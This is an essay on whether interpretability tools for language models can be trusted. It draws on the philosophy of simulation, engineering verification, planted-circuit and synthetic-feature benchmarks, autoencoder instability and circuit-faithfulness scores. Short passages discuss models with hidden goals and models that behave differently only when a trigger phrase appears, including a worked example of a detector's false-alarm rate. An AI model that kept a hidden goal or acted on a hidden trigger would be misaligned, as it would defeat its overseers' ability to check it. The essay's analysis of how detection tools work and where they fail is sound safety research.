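Some philosophers think people can reasonably trust a source before they have any evidence that it is reliable. Tyler Burge argued that people may rely on their senses and on what others tell them, other things being equal. He called this an *entitlement*, and in 1998 he applied the idea to computer-assisted proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his argument assumes the computer passes on mathematical justification without adding anything that needs a different kind of support.

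In *About the warrants of computer-based empirical knowledge*, Barberousse and Vorms (2014) try to state when empirical science can rely on simulations. They borrow Burge's idea of a chain of warrants that runs from experts, methods and mathematical principles to the result. Beisbart (2017) argues that it is reasonable to treat simulations like the senses or testimony and assume that they work.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject default trust in simulations and want trust to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. They argue that Burge's argument about proofs does not apply to simulations, because many features of a simulation need support from experience as well as from mathematics. They also deny that a device inherits the credibility of the methods behind it. People want to know whether a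 particular mathematician is good at mathematics, and don't trust that person just because mathematics is sound.

In interpretability, it is reasonable to trust the lowest-level operations by default, assuming for example that a processor multiplies correctly or that software copied the activations exactly, because people have relied on such operations constantly and errors tend to come to light. We are entitled to default trust only if we have no particular reason for doubt. We do have a reason to doubt the labels, because Ameisen and colleagues found many mistaken ones in the only domain where they could check thoroughly.

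### Skill and the oracle objection

Another proposal is that people should believe a simulation largely because of the skill of those who use and interpret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this view to Hubig and Kaminski (2017) and to Resch and colleagues (2017).

Symons and Alvarado respond that a theory of trust in simulations has to explain how a scientist who relies on an opaque simulation differs from a believer who relies on an oracle. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since an oracle can have highly trained interpreters too.

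The best argument for trusting researchers' craft is that some skills develop through correction. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, so one who has done the job for years has probably learned something. Interpretability researchers get some feedback too, for instance when an intervention doesn't have the effect they predicted. But they seldom find out whether they have interpreted a feature correctly, so years of practice could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

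The objection also applies to computational reliabilism. An oracle may have experts, a long tradition and a community that accepts its answers, all of which are among Durán's indicators. To tell a good tool from an oracle, people need evidence that would probably have looked different if the tool were bad, which is the idea behind severe tests.

### Instruments and calibration

In a 2023 book, Alvarado argued that simulations are best understood as scientific instruments, like telescopes or thermometers. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, trusting a device requires evidence that the particular device is reliable. A sound theory of optics does not guarantee that a particular telescope works well. Engineers refine and calibrate a new instrument over a long period, during which nobody may know how well it works.

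Duede doubts that deep learning fits this picture. He distinguishes two ways people can justify trust in an instrument. Some instruments depend on a physical cause. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users can trust such an instrument under tested conditions even if they don't understand it. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain refraction.

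Other instruments, including simulations, follow a procedure based on theory, so trust in them depends on knowing the principles behind the procedure and when they apply. A deep learning model has no direct causal connection to what its outputs are about, and nobody knows which principles it has learned, if any. Duede argues that such a model isn't like a human expert either, because others can't evaluate its reasons.

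Interpretability tools have an advantage here over most deep learning because they read activations straight from the target model and intervene directly on it. This gives them a causal link to the model, much like the Geiger counter's link to radiation. But the dictionary that turns those activations into "Texas" is also a product of training, so it needs calibrating too. An astronomer could calibrate a telescope by pointing it at a distant tower and then walking to the tower to check what the telescope showed. Researchers have no comparable way to check most features of a large model.

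Duede nevertheless considers interpretability a promising new way to justify trust in deep learning, because researchers use it to observe and experiment on the networks. In 2022, he found its methods fragile and limited to how a model responds to particular inputs. The attribution graphs of 2025 are far more detailed, but each still covers a single prompt.

### Rare errors and untested paths

All these accounts rely on testing at some point, and Symons and Horner argued in 2014 that software is harder to test than it looks. In sciences without software, researchers can use ordinary statistics to describe how errors are distributed. Programs contain conditional instructions, so a fault may appear only when a rare combination of conditions sends the program down a particular path. Symons and Horner conclude that finding the distribution of errors in software would require testing every path,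 which is infeasible for a typical system with more than $10^8$ paths. Just 27 independent yes-or-no branches produce more than $10^8$ paths, and testing them all would take over 11,000 years if each run took an hour.

Testing can estimate how often a program fails without a full check of its code. Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the population of cases the program will handle in use, and it succeeds on all of them. If its failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, whatever the code is. They can't tell which cases will fail, though, and the estimate doesn't apply to a different population of cases.

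The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software used a number format too small to hold one of the velocity values. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. Durán (2025) uses the case in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* to discuss Humphreys's objection that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if its success rate barely changes. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes conditions meant to protect against them.

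Humphreys seems right that a success rate isn't enough. A rare disaster doesn't lower the rate, but it shows that people needed to know something else, such as how the software behaves at higher speeds or how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Similarly, an interpretability tool that is right about a hundred state capitals can miss one dangerous goal and still have an excellent success rate.

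Symons and Horner's argument also applies to language models, in an altered form, because training can put conditions into the weights. Counting branches in the code would miss these conditions and make the model look simple, since the code performs much the same operations for every prompt. For example, a model might behave differently only when a certain phrase appears, and researchers who tested a tool on ordinary prompts would not know how it performs on prompts containing that phrase.

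### Knowing how a tool fails

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) objects that nobody can judge a technical device's reliability entirely from outside. He argues that the judgment requires knowledge of internal features, including the nature and source of the device's errors, and that opacity matters most when someone needs to know how a device fails. A test can show that a device fails one time in twenty, but engineers usually need to know the cause to predict when it will fail.

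One of Durán's own examples supports this. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Durán lists the signs that its software was unreliable: poor testing, cryptic error messages, and no backup safety mechanism to catch a software fault. Only the poor testing is clearly external to the machine. Someone had to look at the machine's design to find the other two.

Reliabilists can accept this without requiring a complete check, because partial knowledge of a device's design can serve as one more indicator. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, knew why their graph didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as the end of the Second World War, and they can expect the same gap wherever the important computation happens in attention. They could work this out from the tool's design without understanding its 30 million features.

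### What a success rate requires

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend the use of opaque machine learning in astronomy under certain conditions. The training data must be diverse, and researchers must keep track of possible biases. They should also test the method in a domain already explored by other means. In a new domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

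These conditions matter in practice. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that could infer the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It worked on galaxies from the simulation that supplied its training data but failed on galaxies from another.

The addition of numbers below 100 is an explored domain for an interpretability tool because researchers can work through every case, which they can't do for the goals of a large commercial model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses computational reliabilism to defend methods that explain a model after training, but Oh concedes that researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare theirs with. Oh answers that in medicine, for example, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which scientists can then test on the disease itself. This doesn't help with a claim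 about what a network computes, because the network is the only thing to test it on.

Even a tool with known success rates can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2% of models have a hidden goal. A tool detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Hidden goal | No hidden goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
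| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability that a model with an alarm really has a hidden goal is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%.$$

The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 models, but about five out of six of its alarms are false. A useless tool that never raised an alarm would be right about 980. This is the generality problem again, because the process seems reliable if we describe it as believing the tool, but not if we describe it as believing the tool's alarms. An alarm is still a good reason to investigate, since it raises the probability of a hidden goal from 2% to 16%.

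Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make about 65% of alarms correct. If a second tool with the original error rates also raised an alarm, the probability that the alarm was correct would rise to about 62%, provided the two tools' errors were independent. But tools trained in similar ways on the same activations may well make the same mistakes.

Researchers would have to estimate all three rates. If they had 20 models with known hidden goals and the tool caught 18, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. Measuring false alarms would require models known to have no hidden goal, which is very hard to establish for a large model. The 2% is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how common hidden goals are. If the true figure were 10%, half of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

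## Testing the tool on cases with known answers

To estimate how often an interpretability tool is right, researchers need cases with known answers. Some have created such cases by training models to hide a goal. Engineers who write simulations have the same need, and they often choose an answer first and then build a problem to fit it.

### How engineers verify a simulation

Roy and Oberkampf divide verification into two tasks. **Code verification** looks for faulty algorithms and programming mistakes. **Solution verification** estimates how far approximations in a particular run moved the result from the exact solution of the equations.

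Code verification is harder for simulations than for most software. Someone testing a payroll program knows what each salary should be. A simulation approximates the solution to equations that usually nobody can solve exactly, so a small discrepancy could come from a bug or from the approximation.

The *method of manufactured solutions* gets around this. Suppose a program solves the equation $\frac{du}{dx} = -u$. An engineer picks an answer, say $u = \sin x$, and adds whatever terms are needed to make it correct:

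$$\frac{du}{dx} = -u + \sin x + \cos x$$

The new equation doesn't have to describe anything in nature, because the test only shows whether the program solves the equation it is given. The engineer runs the program on finer and finer grids and checks that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts.

If the grid cells have length $h$, the error is usually proportional to $h^p$, where $p$ is the method's *order of accuracy*. Engineers can also use this relationship when they don't know the exact answer. Suppose a simulation gives 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The result changes by 0.12 and then by 0.03, so the observed order is

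$$p = \frac{\ln(0.12/0.03)}{\ln 2} = 2.$$

At order 2, halving the cells divides the error by four. The error that remains on the finest grid is therefore a third of the last change, and the estimate for an infinitely fine grid is

$$1.01 - \frac{0.03}{2^2 - 1} = 1.00.$$

*Richardson extrapolation* works only if other errors, such as rounding, are much smaller than the error from the grid. Roy and Oberkampf also warn that some faulty algorithms converge at the proper rate to the wrong solution, so grid refinement can't replace testing on a problem whose answer is known.

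### Networks with planted circuits

The closest thing to a manufactured solution in interpretability is a network whose circuit researchers chose in advance. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program, such as one that sorts or reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The paper suggests that without such networks, interpretability researchers are like people trying to invent a microscope lens without being able to point it at any shape they know.

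Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that none of the networks' features overlap. A method could find the right circuit in a compiled network simply because the network contains little else.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to carry planted circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs. The other is a simplified version of one that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To train a network, they assigned each part of the planned circuit to a place in it and penalised three things:

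- wrong answers on ordinary inputs
- different answers from the compiled and the new network after the same swap, in which an internal value from one input replaces the corresponding value in a run on another
- any change in the answer after a swap *outside* the planned circuit

Earlier work had used the first two penalties, and Gupta and colleagues added the third. Without it, a network that is supposed to compute $3x + 2$ in one place can give the right answers and pass the swap test while other components do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed both swap tests every time on a separate set of inputs.

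They then tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and scored how well each method separated connections inside the planted circuit from those outside. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did best overall. EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. EAP, a simpler gradient method, did poorly.

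ACDC had done about as well as subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to switch off, on circuits that people had found by hand. It was clearly better on InterpBench's planted circuits ($p \approx 0.0004$), where a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, since a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest models. The result for EAP makes this doubtful, as it suggests that a method can fail on planted circuits because of how researchers planted them. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and this would handicap EAP in particular. Yet *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*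 (2026) lists a version of EAP as one of the two best gradient-based methods on *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods on language models.

Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a tool works on language models, because each InterpBench network does one small task, whereas a language model does a great many with the same components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the wider concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. The InterpBench networks do resemble naturally trained ones in some ways. Their weights have a similar distribution, and they are closer than compiled networks to naturally trained ones in how their accuracy changes when the components ACDC selects are removed.

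A planted circuit is also a less certain known answer than $\sin x$. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the planted circuit to zero, instead of swapping in values from another input, the model's answers sometimes changed. They say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable anyway. Scoring is also a problem, since Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a standard score sometimes ranks a worse circuit above the planted one.

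### Synthetic data with known features

The InterpBench networks have too few features to test a sparse autoencoder, so researchers generate artificial activations by adding up feature directions they chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal.

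They trained five types of sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dictionary entries each and measured how well each entry detected the feature it matched best. The best type reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was there. Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap in real language models. A method trained with labels was best at locating the variables a model uses, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons.

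The type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was poor at recovering the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, this autoencoder got better at reconstruction and worse at recovery. This is a reason to be cautious about reconstruction error, such as the 21.7% that Ameisen and colleagues reported for their replacement model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave their dictionaries fewer entries than there were features, which they think is always the case with language models. This makes an autoencoder more likely to mix features together. Autoencoders can also miss features when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the dictionary had 3,200 entries, the same as the number of features. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost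 none of the features, while a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs with near-perfect reconstruction, none of which recovered the whole dictionary.

These tests are easier than real ones in one important respect, because the artificial activations are sums of fixed directions and a language model's may not be. They are good evidence that current autoencoders can miss features even under favourable conditions. But 0.88 is not an estimate of accuracy on a language model, since nobody knows how many features such a model has, how much they overlap or how they depend on one another.

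### Does anything play the part of grid refinement?

Dictionary size is the obvious candidate. If a larger dictionary worked like a finer grid, each doubling would change the features less than the one before.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Its experiment used networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on simple logical tasks, and dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a weak penalty on activity, the effective number of features kept growing as the dictionary grew. With a stronger penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. So whether the count converges depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and even a steady count doesn't show that different dictionaries contain the same features.

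In language models, a larger dictionary often contains different features, not just more precise versions of the old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and finds some entries in the larger ones that resemble earlier entries and others that are new. It concludes that the choice of size is subjective. Researchers have named two ways in which features change:

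- **Feature splitting** replaces a general feature with several more specific ones.
- **Feature absorption** leaves gaps in a general feature where a specific one has taken over. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a feature for words that start with S is inactive on the word "short".

Absorption can happen even if the training works perfectly. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and each has length 1. If the dictionary has an entry for each, the word "short" activates both, and their total activity is 2. If the second entry points in the combined direction instead, it can reproduce the same activations alone with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A penalty on total activity therefore pushes the autoencoder towards absorption, without reducing accuracy. Better training would bring the autoencoder closer to the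 wrong answer, as with the faulty algorithms that Roy and Oberkampf warn about.

Another check is to change the *random seed*, which sets the numbers that training starts from. If autoencoders converged on a network's real features, two runs that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). When autoencoders with 131,000 entries were trained on part of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 30% of features appeared in both runs. For autoencoders with about 32,000 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% appeared in both. Even across nine runs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries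 reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a more mixed picture. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared on average in about 75% of the others. More training helped only up to a point. About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (fragments of text), meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The share of unstable features followed no consistent trend as the dictionary grew:

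| Network and layer | 16,384 entries | 32,768 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

An engineer would expect every row to shrink steadily, as the first one does.

The number of entries that an autoencoder may use at once can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with three seeds on the small model Pythia 70M. With 64 entries active at a time, 64% of features appeared in all three runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active entries and 3% with 256. At 256, most entries had almost stopped responding to anything, but even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable.

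All three research teams gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes the features easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree even less.

Disagreement between seeds is less damaging than it looks, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. In synthetic data with 20 features in a single plane, the runs tended to find the plane but not the individual features. A claim about a group of related features, such as the "Texas" group in the Dallas finding, may therefore be easier to reproduce than a claim about one feature.

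Agreement doesn't prove that a feature is right, either. If the training objective favours absorption, every run may absorb the same feature. Agreement is still worth checking for, and Lim and colleagues found a way to predict it from a single run. Six statistics from that run predicted which features would be stable, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its neighbours. To the team's surprise, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones.

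### Approximation error in patching

Researchers can check some approximations in interpretability against an exact answer. In *activation patching*, they replace an internal value with the one from another prompt. This is exact but slow, because every connection needs its own run.

*Attribution patching*, the idea behind EAP, estimates the effects of all connections from a single pass forwards and backwards through the network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula. For a single value that is $x$ on the first prompt and $x'$ on the second, it comes to

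$$s = (x - x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ measures the output and the slope is taken at $x$. The estimate is good only if $L$ changes roughly in a straight line between the two values.

Attribution patching can miss an effect entirely, as an invented example shows. Suppose $L = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat after that, and the two prompts give $x = 3$ and $x' = 0$. Exact patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. But the slope at $x = 3$ is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0.

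EAP-IG instead averages the slope over many points between the two values. In this example, 10 evenly spaced points give an effect of 0.9, 100 points give 0.99 and 1,000 give 0.999. Adding points is a true counterpart of grid refinement because, by calculus, the estimate approaches the exact effect. The averaging may also explain why EAP-IG did well on the InterpBench networks, which have tiny gradients, when EAP did not.

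The guarantee is weaker when many values change together, as they do when a method scores all connections at once. The scores add up to the total change, but the values can interact, so a single score may differ from the exact effect of patching that connection alone. Researchers can measure this error by patching some connections one at a time and comparing the effects with the scores. They should include a random sample of the connections the method rated unimportant, because the worst errors of this kind will be among them.

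### Ordinary software faults

A bug can also invalidate a finding, but many interpretability programs are easier to test than a simulation because the exact correct result of a test is known. If a researcher replaces a value in the network with the same value from a run on the same prompt, nothing should change. If the researcher replaces every value with those from a second prompt, the network should give the second prompt's answer. A program that compares dictionaries should find complete overlap between a dictionary and a reordered copy of itself.

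Researchers can introduce faults when they move a method or test from one program to another. Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench's planted circuits from lists of components to lists of connections. They noticed that simply copying the listed connections could leave out part of what the original circuits computed, so they checked that each converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original under three kinds of intervention.

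Seth and colleagues say that most circuit-finding methods come in separate code repositories with incompatible formats. Their toolkit contains 13 methods. They tested six on four families of language models, but checked the other seven only on a single task with GPT-2. A program that works on GPT-2 can fail on a newer model with a different design.

### Which practices carry over

These software tests work here just as they do in engineering, because mathematics determines the correct result in advance. The same is true of using more points in EAP-IG to compute a single value.

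Results from tests on planted circuits and synthetic features carry over only partly to real language models. An engineer testing a simulation program knows every term in its equations and can construct a solution that exercises all of them. If the program passes, the engineer has good reason to expect it to handle other solutions of the same equations. But nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model does. Tests with known answers can expose a bad tool and show what kinds of circuit or feature a good one finds, but we can't assume the tool will succeed as often on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

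Refining the dictionary has no such mathematical basis, although there are theorems about recovering sparse features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a suitable method can recover the features from a layer whose width is roughly proportional to the number active at once. But the guarantees depend on how the features' values are distributed and how much error is acceptable, and the features in a trained network are usually unknown. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* points out that training may also fail to reach the best dictionary, and even the best dictionary may contain absorbed features.

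So no theorem guarantees that a larger or better-trained autoencoder will converge on the features a language model uses. Researchers should still vary the autoencoder's size and random seed, because a finding that disappears under those changes is probably an artefact of the tool. But they can't extrapolate from a series of dictionaries to the right one, the way an engineer can extrapolate from 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 to 1.00.

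## Testing the explanation by intervening on the model

A tool that finds planted circuits can still produce a wrong explanation of a language model. Researchers come closest to validating the explanation itself when they change values inside the model and check whether the effects match what the explanation predicts.

### Removing parts of the network

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. The next layer still needs a number where the component's output used to be, so researchers have to put something in its place:

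- **Zero ablation** inserts a zero.
- **Mean ablation** inserts the component's average value over many prompts.
- **Resampling** inserts the value the component had on another prompt, called the donor.

If a circuit produces a behaviour, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous, and uses statistical tests to check six published circuits against such criteria.

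The result can depend on what replaces a component's output. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ comes from the circuit and $b$ from a component outside it. If $b$ is 1 on every prompt, the neuron passes on $a$. Mean ablation and resampling both leave $b$ at 1, so the circuit keeps working. Zero ablation makes the neuron output 0 whenever $a$ is 1 or less, so the circuit looks broken even though $b$ only supplied a constant.

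Now suppose $b$ is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. Its mean is still 1, a value it never takes. If $a = 0.8$, the neuron outputs 0 or 1.8 in the intact network, but always 0.8 under mean ablation. Resampling uses only values of $b$ that occur, though it can combine values of $a$ and $b$ that never occur together.

### Swapping values between prompts

Activation patching shows which components carry the difference between two chosen prompts, but it misses anything the prompts have in common. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which studied small models trained on Python code. The model had to complete a line differently depending on whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching overlooked the part of the model that copied the name to the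 end of the text. Patching easily produced circuits that scored well, but the researchers found them unsatisfying.

An *interchange intervention* is a patch for which the explanation predicts a particular new answer. Researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm, match its variables to places in the network, and make the same swap in the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical foundation for treating such an algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network.

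Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum in a certain place, and then adds $z$. On the base prompt 1, 2, 3 that place should hold 3, and on the source prompt 4, 5, 6 it should hold 9. If a researcher copies the value from the source run into the base run, the network should answer $9 + 3 = 12$. The explanation tested by replacing Texas with California also predicted a specific answer, "Sacramento", and not just some change.

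*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_M(b_i, s_i) = \hat{y}_H(b_i, s_i)\}$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source prompts, $\hat{y}_M$ is the network's answer after the swap, and $\hat{y}_H$ is the algorithm's answer. The term in the sum is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

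If 85 of 100 swaps match, the accuracy is 85%, but this can overstate the evidence for the explanation. Suppose that in 40 of the pairs $x + y$ happens to be the same on both prompts, so the algorithm predicts no change. Those 40 swaps would match even at a place that the network never uses. If all 40 matched, then only 45 of the 60 swaps that really tested the explanation matched, or 75%.

### Causal scrubbing

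*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts by an AI safety organisation, an explanation amounts to a claim about which activations researchers can resample without changing the network's behaviour. Gao and colleagues break the test into two conditions:

- If the explanation treats two values as meaning the same thing, researchers must be able to exchange them without harming performance.
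- If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, researchers must be able to replace its value with any value it takes on the training data.

In the addition example, the stored value from a prompt that starts 1, 2 should be interchangeable with the one from a prompt that starts 0, 3, because both sums are 3. Randomly replacing anything outside the proposed mechanism should also leave the model's behavior intact.

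One way to score the result is to measure how much of the network's performance survives scrubbing. Suppose the network's average loss, a measure of its error, is 0.2 normally, 3.0 when its answers have nothing to do with the prompts, and 0.9 after scrubbing. The explanation then recovers $(3.0 - 0.9)/(3.0 - 0.2) = 75\%$ of the difference. The missing 25% means the explanation left something out or treated different values as equivalent.

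### A score for faithfulness

Tests of circuits often compare whole probability distributions instead of single answers. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ departs from $p$. Geng and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $S$ under a type of ablation $a$ as the negative of its average value over a set of validation prompts $V$:

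$$F_a(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The intact model gives the distribution $p_M$, and the circuit gives $p_{S,a}$ when researchers replace the signals outside it. The best possible score is 0.

Here is an invented case with two prompts, each of which the model can answer with "yes" or "no":

| | Intact model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
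|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", prompt 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "yes", prompt 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | | −0.010 | −0.100 |
| Same preferred answer as the model | | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Circuit A differs from the model only on prompt 1, where the divergence is $0.55 \ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 \ln(0.45/0.55) \approx 0.020$, or 0.010 averaged over both prompts. Circuit B's divergence on prompt 2 is about 0.201, which averages to 0.100. A therefore scores better, although it gives the wrong answer on one of the two prompts and B never does.

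### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used ten of the InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models for which other researchers had already proposed circuits by hand. Three were for GPT-2: naming the right person in a sentence about two people, completing a range of years with a later year, and producing the letters of an acronym. In the fourth, a small four-layer model completed the documentation of a Python function.

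They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured its *held-out behaviour*, the share of its answers that matched the intact model's, mistakes included. For the task about years, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. They always used resampling to measure held-out behaviour, with three donors for each prompt. They paired only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit could do better just by keeping more of the model. They called a pair *misranked* if the circuit with better held-out behaviour had the lower faithfulness score.

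The researchers first made variants of the known circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others. They used no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. Across the fourteen tasks, resampling misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of variants. Zero ablation was far worse on some tasks. On the task about years, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, no better than chance, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher did about 25 percentage points worse on average.

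Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. Besides EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, they used Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets show the average loss of held-out behaviour from the wrong choice, in percentage points.

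| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Two other common metrics, the differences in probability and in raw score between the right and wrong answers, did about as badly under resampling. Sometimes all three metrics ranked the worse circuit above the better one.

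The misranking rates under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4%, are less alarming than they look. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so one percentage point is only three answers. That means many of the mistakes were close calls. EAP-IG probably had the highest rate partly because its circuits averaged 98% and 99.7% on two of the tasks, which left little to tell them apart. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some misranking also comes from comparing a score for distributions with a score for answers, as with circuits A and B. The zero-ablation results are harder to excuse because some of the losses were large.

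### Why a circuit's surroundings matter

Geng and colleagues blame *context distortion*. The components of a circuit take input from the rest of the model, so when researchers replace that input to isolate the circuit, they change what the circuit computes.

The neuron that outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival component outputs $0.3a$. With $b = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, the neuron contributes 0.8 and the rival 0.24. If a researcher sets $b$ to zero, the neuron contributes nothing, but the rival still contributes 0.24 because it doesn't depend on $b$. The rival now ranks higher in the test, even though it matters less in the intact network.

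To test their account, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake appeared on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the surrounding signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried ten random selections of signals at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. They counted a reversal only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

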